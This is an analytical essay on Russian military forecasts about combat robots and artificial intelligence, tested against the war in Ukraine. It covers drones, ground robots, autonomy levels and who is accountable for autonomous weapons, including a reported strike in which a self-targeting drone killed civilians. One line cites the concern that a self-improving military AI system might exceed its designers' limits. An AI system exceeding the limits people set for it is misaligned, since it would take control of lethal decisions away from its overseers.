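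American spending showed the same gap. Boris Putilin, a historian and veteran of Russian military intelligence, told the round table that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's budget for unmanned systems went to aircraft, just over 9 per cent to naval systems and about 1 per cent to ground systems. Russia's experience in Syria also supported Khamzatov's view. The Uran-9, a small unmanned tank, had notable failures there, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

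He wanted theorists to work out how a robot should behave in each stage of an operation, from receiving orders and gathering information to fighting, withdrawing and redeploying. He wanted them to treat it both as a separate combat unit and as one element of a combined force. He also called for common standards for programming and exchanging data, because robots from different manufacturers cannot fight together if they do not "speak the same language". This is probably his most practical proposal, and the networked forces that he and Popov describe in their book would depend on it. However, if robots share common standards, an enemy who learns to break into one may be able to break into all of them.

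### Robots in *War of the Future*

Popov and Khamzatov's book is closer to Popov's caution than to Khamzatov's forecasts of robotic armies. Wawrzeniuk and Göransson report that the two colonels expect artificial intelligence to lead to autonomous and semi-autonomous platforms in the coming decades, mainly for supply, maintenance and other support for military action. The colonels also foresee missiles equipped with artificial intelligence and various land and air systems for reconnaissance and intelligence gathering.

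They are pessimistic about combat robots because of their likely price, the limited tasks such robots could perform and the possible consequences of using them. They think human soldiers will remain superior for the foreseeable future except in contaminated areas, an exception Popov also made at the round table. In the short term, they expect automated systems to handle only specific tactical tasks, but cooperation between people and robots may improve later (pp. 602–608).

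Their forecast about missiles shows a problem with Popov's definition of a robot. At the round table he gave "smart" missiles as an example of careless use of the word "robot", and Khamzatov agreed, saying there were many reasons why they were not robots but listing none. Yet a missile that uses artificial intelligence to find and choose its own target has a high degree of independence from people, so it would be a robot in Popov's sense. If such missiles count, Popov and Khamzatov expect robots to do some of the killing fairly soon, and their scepticism applies mainly to robots that would replace infantry.

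Popov and Khamzatov do not apply the cost rule consistently either, because their automated "infantry helicopter" would cost far more than most of its targets in a city.

### Who answers for a robot's mistakes

Colonel General Aleksandr Postnikov, deputy chief of the General Staff from 2012 to 2014, had much higher hopes for humanoid robots. Citing unnamed forecasts, he told the round table that armies could widely introduce truly autonomous robots into their ground forces in the 2020s and 2030s, when humanoid models would be sophisticated enough and relatively cheap. Price is the main difference between this forecast and Popov's. In the illustrative example above, a humanoid robot that cost $50,000 instead of $1,000,000 would satisfy the rule even if the army lost one in every attack.

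Postnikov accepted that semi-autonomous machines for support tasks would come first. He also named two requirements that Popov had not mentioned. A combat robot must be fast enough for modern battle, and it must need very little human maintenance, because otherwise the enemy will attack the technicians and halt the "mechanical" army.

He then asked whether the manufacturer, the programmer, the commander or someone else would be responsible if a robot killed civilians, or if faulty software made it kill its own side's soldiers. Putilin asked who could guarantee that an armed robot would not malfunction, catch a virus or fall under enemy control, and he worried that terrorists might get such weapons. When an American drone pilot killed civilians by mistake, he said, there was at least a person to hold to account, but if the drone chose its own targets there might be nobody. He thought no one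 could stop progress in robotics and called for international control of work on artificial intelligence and combat robots.

Popov and Khamzatov did not discuss any of these risks in their own statements. Khamzatov mentioned enemy countermeasures, but only as something that could make a robot ineffective. Popov's narrow definition may partly explain his silence, because a remotely controlled machine has an operator who can answer for it, and he thought hardly any other kind existed. Russian practice still fit that pattern in 2019, when only a human operator could decide to open fire, according to two Russian analysts whom Thomas quotes. But both men expected autonomous platforms and intelligent missiles in the coming decades, and a theory of such weapons needs some account of who controls them.

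Vasily Burenok, a reserve major general and president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, later discussed these questions much more fully. In *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs*, Burenok (2021) identified eight problems, most of them connected with the laws of war. One of them, the "problem of the judge", is Postnikov's question about responsibility. Some specialists would hold the commander responsible, but Burenok doubted that this was right, since a commander cannot control a system with strong artificial intelligence. He saw no obvious solution.

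He shared Putilin's fear of hacking and terrorists and added problems that nobody at the round table had raised. Electronic attack or an explosion might disrupt a system's decision-making. A self-improving system might exceed the limits its designers intended. A system would also have to recognise medics, wounded soldiers and people surrendering. Burenok reported calls for an international agreement and for national rules on development and testing. He dismissed the Pentagon's ethical principles as a declaration of good intentions with no means of carrying them out.

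### Among Russian writers on military AI

Popov and Burenok have similar complaints about terminology. Fink (2021), in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, reviewed another article from that year, in which Burenok criticised the fashion for calling simple automation "artificial intelligence". He reserved the term for computers that can make decisions with incomplete information in changing conditions, learn, and improve their own software. He also thought it made no sense to build a military system that could do as wide a range of tasks as a person, because it would take too much work and be inefficient. Popov's objection to androids is similar, but Burenok applied his to artificial intelligence in general.

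Burenok's definition creates a difficulty for him, because the ability he thought separated real artificial intelligence from automation was also the one he considered most dangerous. He warned in the same article that letting a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms was a very risky path. Popov has a similar problem, because he reserves the name "robot" for machines with a high degree of independence, which makes responsibility hard to assign.

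The wider Russian debate has mostly shared the two colonels' doubts about humanoid soldiers. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compared Russian and Chinese military writing from January 2014 to October 2024 and found that Russian authors usually rejected "terminator" androids and expected autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop. Burenok himself now puts remote control first, and in *Battlefield Robotization* (2025) he predicted assault units of remotely controlled robots in the near future. He thought doglike machines had good prospects but did not rule out humanoid ones.

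The Finnish scholars Puranen and Kukkola write that Russian military scholars began warning about the ethical risks of artificial intelligence in combat in the early 2020s. But Postnikov and Putilin had raised such risks in 2016, at the round table that Puranen and Kukkola cite for its predictions about robots. Popov's demand for Russian-made parts was also typical of the debate, whose participants see technological independence as a condition of being a great power.

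Other Russian military writers often want artificial intelligence to help commanders understand a battle and plan operations, but in Popov and Khamzatov's forecasts it mainly runs supply platforms and guides missiles. Burenok thought a commander's task was much harder to automate than a weapon, because situations in war do not repeat and no programmer can write rules for all of them in advance. In Popov and Khamzatov's "knowledge-centric" war, troops would share their commander's understanding, but people would still have to use it.

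Most of these Russian forecasts are modest by Chinese standards. Puranen and Kukkola found that Chinese authors expect artificial intelligence to transform warfare and the structure of armies, with machines eventually doing the fighting while people direct them from the rear. Russian authors more often see artificial intelligence as an important new tool and say little about its effect on military organisation. Popov and Khamzatov do want new kinds of units, but because of irregular and psychological war, not artificial intelligence.

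## The forecasts compared with the war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022, is the first good test of Popov and Khamzatov's forecasts. They wrote of the near future or the coming decades and gave no dates, so the war can test the direction of their forecasts but not the timing. Most of the figures below come from Ukraine, which has an interest in reporting high Russian losses and publishes little about its own.

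### The cost rule

Popov's rule that a weapon must not cost more than its target describes much of this war well. Both armies rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using an onboard camera. These typically cost a few hundred dollars each, so an army can lose a hundred of them for every tank it destroys and still lose far less money than the enemy. Adding some autonomy raises the price only a little. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) puts the cheapest AI module from one Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, at $150.

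Ground robots have also become cheaper. The Kuryer ("Courier"), a small tracked robot that a pro-Russian blogger developed with volunteers, cost about $11,000 in 2024, according to Bendett's *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War*. The defence ministry's pre-war Platforma-M cost about $70,000. Against the $50,000 machine-gun post in the earlier example, an army that lost a Kuryer in every attack would still satisfy the rule if one attack in four succeeded. With the Platforma-M, even if every attack succeeded, the robot would have to survive about three in ten.

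Almost none of the combat robots that Russia had shown before the invasion, including the Uran-9, had appeared at the front by May 2024. Price was one reason, but Bendett points out that the ministry built very few of them, tested most of them where nobody was trying to destroy them, and never explained publicly how units would cope with losing them.

The rule works less well for defence. Burenok, in his 2025 article on battlefield robots, concedes that air defence often costs more than the drones it faces. Armies still fire expensive missiles at cheap drones because what they are protecting, such as a power station, is worth more than the drone.

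Popov's rule also left out the soldiers a robot replaces, and protecting them turned out to be a main reason for buying one. In a March 2026 presentation, the Centre for Strategic Research North-West, a Russian think tank, argues that robots change which attacks a commander will order. A commander who would reject an attack that put a crew at moderate risk can accept one without a crew even if it will probably fail. The rule was sound for choosing between cheap and expensive machines, but it underestimated how much an army would pay to keep people out of danger.

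### In the air and on the ground

The gap that Khamzatov saw between aerial and ground robots was still very large a decade later. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year, according to a Reuters report cited in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Ukraine ordered just over 22,000 ground robots in the first seven months of 2026, according to *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*, an article from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media. Both figures come from parties to the war, and they cover different countries and years. Scaled to a full year, Ukraine's ground robot orders would equal about one-fortieth of Russia's drone output.

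Their tasks also differ. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones accounted for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Richard Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). The vast majority of ground-robot missions in October 2026 were simple supply runs, though the robots also evacuated wounded soldiers, laid and cleared mines, and attacked (Farrell, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). Ukraine's defence ministry counted a record 31,398 ground-robot missions that month, about a thousand a day, compared with 7,511 in January. Units earn points towards new equipment for each successful mission they log, which gives them a reason to log every one.

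The growth fits Khamzatov's comparison with early aircraft, although he did not foresee that drones overhead would create the demand for ground robots. Burenok writes that ordinary trucks supplying troops can now get no closer than 20–40 kilometres to the line of contact, and that drones and ground robots increasingly carry supplies the rest of the way.

Russia uses ground robots on a large scale too, although Ukrainian counts of its losses conflict. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213. Some of the difference may arise because one figure covers hits and the other covers destroyed machines.

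### How much autonomy is in use

The two colonels correctly expected people to keep steering most machines for some time. Drones were "still mostly flown by pilots" in June 2026, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). The Russian think tank's presentation places current military machines between levels one and three on a five-level scale.

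| Level | The operator's part | When the think tank expects wide use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remote control | Steers the machine throughout | Now and over the next five years |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Supervises while the machine does some tasks | Now and over the next five years |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Steps in if the mission goes wrong | Within ten years |
| 4. High autonomy | None, but only in limited settings | Within ten years |
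| 5. Full autonomy | None, and machines also act as a group | After 2035 |

Most artificial intelligence at the front handles one task within a mission that a person directs. For example, the pilot picks a target and the drone follows it for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use on the front line. One of them analyses live drone video and, by his account, detects about 70 per cent of enemy equipment in around 2.2 seconds.

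An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, the Russians repainted their aircraft and put tyres on them, which may confuse software trained to recognise ordinary aircraft.

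Armies can also defeat jamming without autonomy, by running a fibre-optic cable from the drone to the pilot. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that cable-linked models rose from about a fifth to 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses. This is good evidence for Popov's side, since a force under heavy jamming mostly chose to keep its pilots.

But some weapons already choose their own targets. In October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian attack drone that identifies and selects targets by itself, according to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) describes an attack on 6 July 2026 in which a Russian Molniya drone with no link to its operator chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian intelligence has also reported cruise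 missiles that can search for and choose targets, according to the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group.

These weapons are robots in Popov's sense, and they appeared in combat within about ten years of the round table. They are still a small part of the war. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that such drones did not yet dominate the battlefield but plausibly could within a few years.

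Popov and Khamzatov were therefore right that remote control would come first. They expected autonomy to matter mainly in supply and support, but jamming made it most valuable in the last seconds of an attack. Their forecast of missiles with artificial intelligence was more accurate, because an attack drone that finds its own target is much the same thing. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, Postnikov's 2016 question about who answers for a robot that kills civilians became a practical one. Ukraine's stated principle is to keep a person involved in combat decisions, but Tsvok told Reuters that people might eventually slow those decisions down.

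### Civilian technology and Russian parts

Popov expected demand for civilian and dual-use robots to exceed military demand in the near future. He gave neither a date nor a way to measure demand, so nobody can check that forecast. He also wanted the defence industry to lead development and every part to come from Russia, but neither happened during the war.

Many of the small drones and robots that Russian soldiers used in the first two years of the war came from outside the arms industry. Volunteers bought Chinese DJI camera drones, assembled FPV drones and built ground robots, often from commercial components. Soldiers put some together near the front. Bendett reports that Putin praised this "People's VPK" (VPK is the Russian abbreviation for the defence industry) and said there were too many projects for the ministry to track. But volunteers could not produce as many machines as factories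 could, so a good design still needed a factory to mass-produce it.

According to the Centre for Strategic Research North-West, technology used to pass from the arms industry to civilian companies and now passes the other way. The think tank says production had to be improvised in 2022 because the regular military structures were not ready. It also notes that both sides can buy the same civilian technology, so an advantage lasts only weeks or months. Popov did not discuss this disadvantage.

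Russia is still far from building its drones with its own parts. The drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). Small drones on both sides also depend heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. Sherman's opinion article *Russia's domestic drone push is a mixed bag* (2026) argues that more than a decade of promoting domestic technology has shown that Russia can produce excellent software but is often very poor at hardware.

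Popov's worry about foreign suppliers was reasonable, but an army that waited for Russian chips would have had far fewer drones.

### Soldiers and combat robots

Popov and Khamzatov thought human soldiers would remain superior to combat robots for the foreseeable future, except on contaminated ground. They did not say what soldiers would be superior at, and whether soldiers are superior now depends on the task.

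Machines do much of the killing. Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between 1 January and 25 October 2026, and that it has video of every strike. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives monthly figures ranging from about 26,000 in February to 34,000 in March. The General Staff's separate estimate of Russian casualties from all weapons reached a record 68,104 killed and wounded in November, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November*.

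Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones and robots, say they hit more than 20,000 Russian soldiers that month. That is about 29 per cent of the General Staff's total. The figure leaves out losses caused by drones that ordinary brigades fly, and the two counts use different methods. All these numbers are Ukrainian counts of Russian losses.

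Robots have done less well at taking ground. In March 2024, FPV drones found and destroyed several Kuryers that were attacking Ukrainian trenches. In autumn 2026, Ukraine reportedly sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman without any soldiers. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes the account to Russian sources. Russian drones defeated the attack. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) thought the defeat would not matter much, because Ukraine was building tens of thousands of ground robots and the next group might get through.

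In an earlier attack, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade used FPV drones and ground robots to make Russian troops in Kharkiv Oblast surrender, with no Ukrainian soldiers in the assault. Sass calls the operation "fully autonomous" in *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, but this is misleading if pilots flew the drones, as they normally do with FPV models.

Weather still limits drones. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces' daily count of soldiers hit fell from 688 to 437 when Russian troops attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk in fog on 13 November 2026. A one-day fall could have other causes, but fog is an obvious one for weapons that depend on cameras.

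Popov's forecast holds for androids and, so far, for most ground assaults, but not for killing soldiers in the open, where a cheap, remotely piloted drone often does better than an infantryman. His exception for radioactive ground also turned out to be more important than he realised. Drones have made a belt of ordinary countryside so dangerous that armies send machines in first, much as he expected them to do on contaminated land.

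### Elite troops, helicopters and networks

Popov and Khamzatov wanted small, mobile elite units for wars against irregular fighters. In cities, they wanted automated helicopters to replace infantry fighting vehicles. Russia tried something similar against a regular army on the first day of the invasion. Helicopters landed a few hundred airborne troops at Hostomel airfield, just outside Kyiv, to hold the runway for transport planes bringing reinforcements. Ukrainian troops counterattacked and shelled the runway, and the planes never landed. Russian ground columns reached the airfield the next day, but Russia abandoned its attack on Kyiv about five weeks later.

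The two colonels wanted regular forces for a war of this kind, so the failure does not refute their plan for elite units, though it does count against their helicopter. Burenok writes that crewed aircraft have almost stopped appearing over the battlefield, and that attack helicopters now fire rockets from a distance, with an effect more psychological than physical. A helicopter carrying six soldiers into a defended city would be in much greater danger than one firing from a distance.

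Popov and Khamzatov had better grounds for doubting the infantry fighting vehicle. Burenok, the president of a Russian military academy, acknowledges that such vehicles now carry troops to the edge of the battle and no longer support their attack, while tanks mostly serve as heavily armoured artillery, firing from hidden positions. However, he would replace the tank with a remotely controlled armoured vehicle rather than a helicopter.

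The front then settled into attrition. The think tank's presentation compares it with the trenches of the First World War, because drones detect any large force before it can attack. Russian infantry attack in small groups, as Popov and Khamzatov recommended for other wars, but these groups are often expendable and have little freedom to decide. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) cites Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps as saying that a junior commander with a deadline from above cannot stop a failing attack. The two colonels had expected the opposite, that "knowledge-centric" war would decentralise command.

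Their forecast that networks would shorten the time between seeing a target and hitting it was much more accurate. The Russian think tank estimates that this time fell from hours before the 2020s to minutes in 2022–26. Ukraine has gone further than Russia in this, with an integrated battle-management system called Delta. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russia was still trying to develop an equivalent.

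The war also confirmed the main weakness in their theory, which is that an equal opponent attacks the network. Both sides constantly jam each other's signals. After Russia lost access to the Starlink satellite service in early 2026, it relied more on drones that relay signals to one another. Postnikov had warned that an enemy would attack the technicians behind a "mechanical" army, and Russia similarly hunts Ukrainian drone pilots.

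The forecast of swarming has come true only partly. Ukrainian units combine heavy bomber drones with smaller ones against the same target, but people coordinate them. Burenok wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet used robots as a self-organising group to carry out real combat tasks in unpredictable conditions.

### Russia's new drone forces

Russia reorganised more slowly than it bought drones. Ukraine formed its Unmanned Systems Forces in 2024. Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced plans for a similar branch that December, and one of the branch's senior officers said in November 2025 that it existed. A separate centre called Rubicon specialises in drone warfare and makes Ukrainian pilots a priority target. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that the defence ministry has also set up a service that gives drone developers data from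 combat. This brings outsiders into military work, as the two colonels had wanted.

Burenok thinks these changes do not go far enough. He wants Russia to rethink the structure, equipment and tactics of all its conventional forces, while leaving its strategic forces as they are. His proposals include robotic versions of every type of ground weapon, fewer people on the battlefield and fewer people controlling machines.

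Much of his research programme repeats what Khamzatov asked for in 2016, such as working out what robots should do at each stage of an operation. Russia had therefore used robots in a major war for more than three years without settling questions that Khamzatov had raised before the war.

Burenok's solution is a library of combat scenarios. Software would compare a new order with the library, choose the closest scenario, simulate the fight repeatedly and pick the best plan. This proposal is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that situations in war do not repeat. A library would help with routine supply runs or mine clearing, but an enemy who learned its scenarios could depart from them.

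### Non-military means

Popov and Khamzatov claimed that non-military means could defeat a state while its army remained intact. Russia had tried many of these means against Ukraine before 2022. It cut gas supplies, broadcast propaganda, supported friendly politicians and, according to Western governments, attacked the power grid with malicious software. None of this brought Ukraine under Russian control, and Russia then invaded with a large army. In 2014, Popov and Khamzatov had listed Ukraine among the states whose armed forces failed to save them, but in 2022 its armed forces kept the state from falling.

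Western pressure on Russia has not decided the war either. Governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022 and imposed sanctions on much of the economy, but Russia kept fighting. Money and information have still mattered a great deal, though they have sustained the fighting more than replaced it. Foreign aid keeps Ukraine supplied, and that aid depends on public support abroad.

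Popov and Khamzatov were right that a country at war would have no safe rear. Both sides regularly strike power stations, fuel depots and factories far from the front, and Ukrainian drones with automatic terminal guidance attack supply lines more than 100 kilometres behind the front. But the weapons used against the rear are mostly explosives, whereas the two colonels had emphasised social, informational and financial attacks.

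They could reply that the war is not over and that the Soviet Union took decades to collapse. They claimed only that non-military means can sometimes be enough, and set no date or conditions, so one war cannot disprove the claim. The war does show that such means failed even though Russia had many advantages, including a shared border, economic ties and a widely understood language.

Mass attacks have accompanied even the diplomacy. American, Ukrainian and Russian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, just after the Ukrainian General Staff counted 2,980 Russian casualties on 8 November, a record for one day. Rushton writes that Moscow has repeatedly stepped up its operations before peace efforts to project an image of success. This pattern is closer to Gerasimov's view, in which force backs political measures, than to Popov and Khamzatov's.
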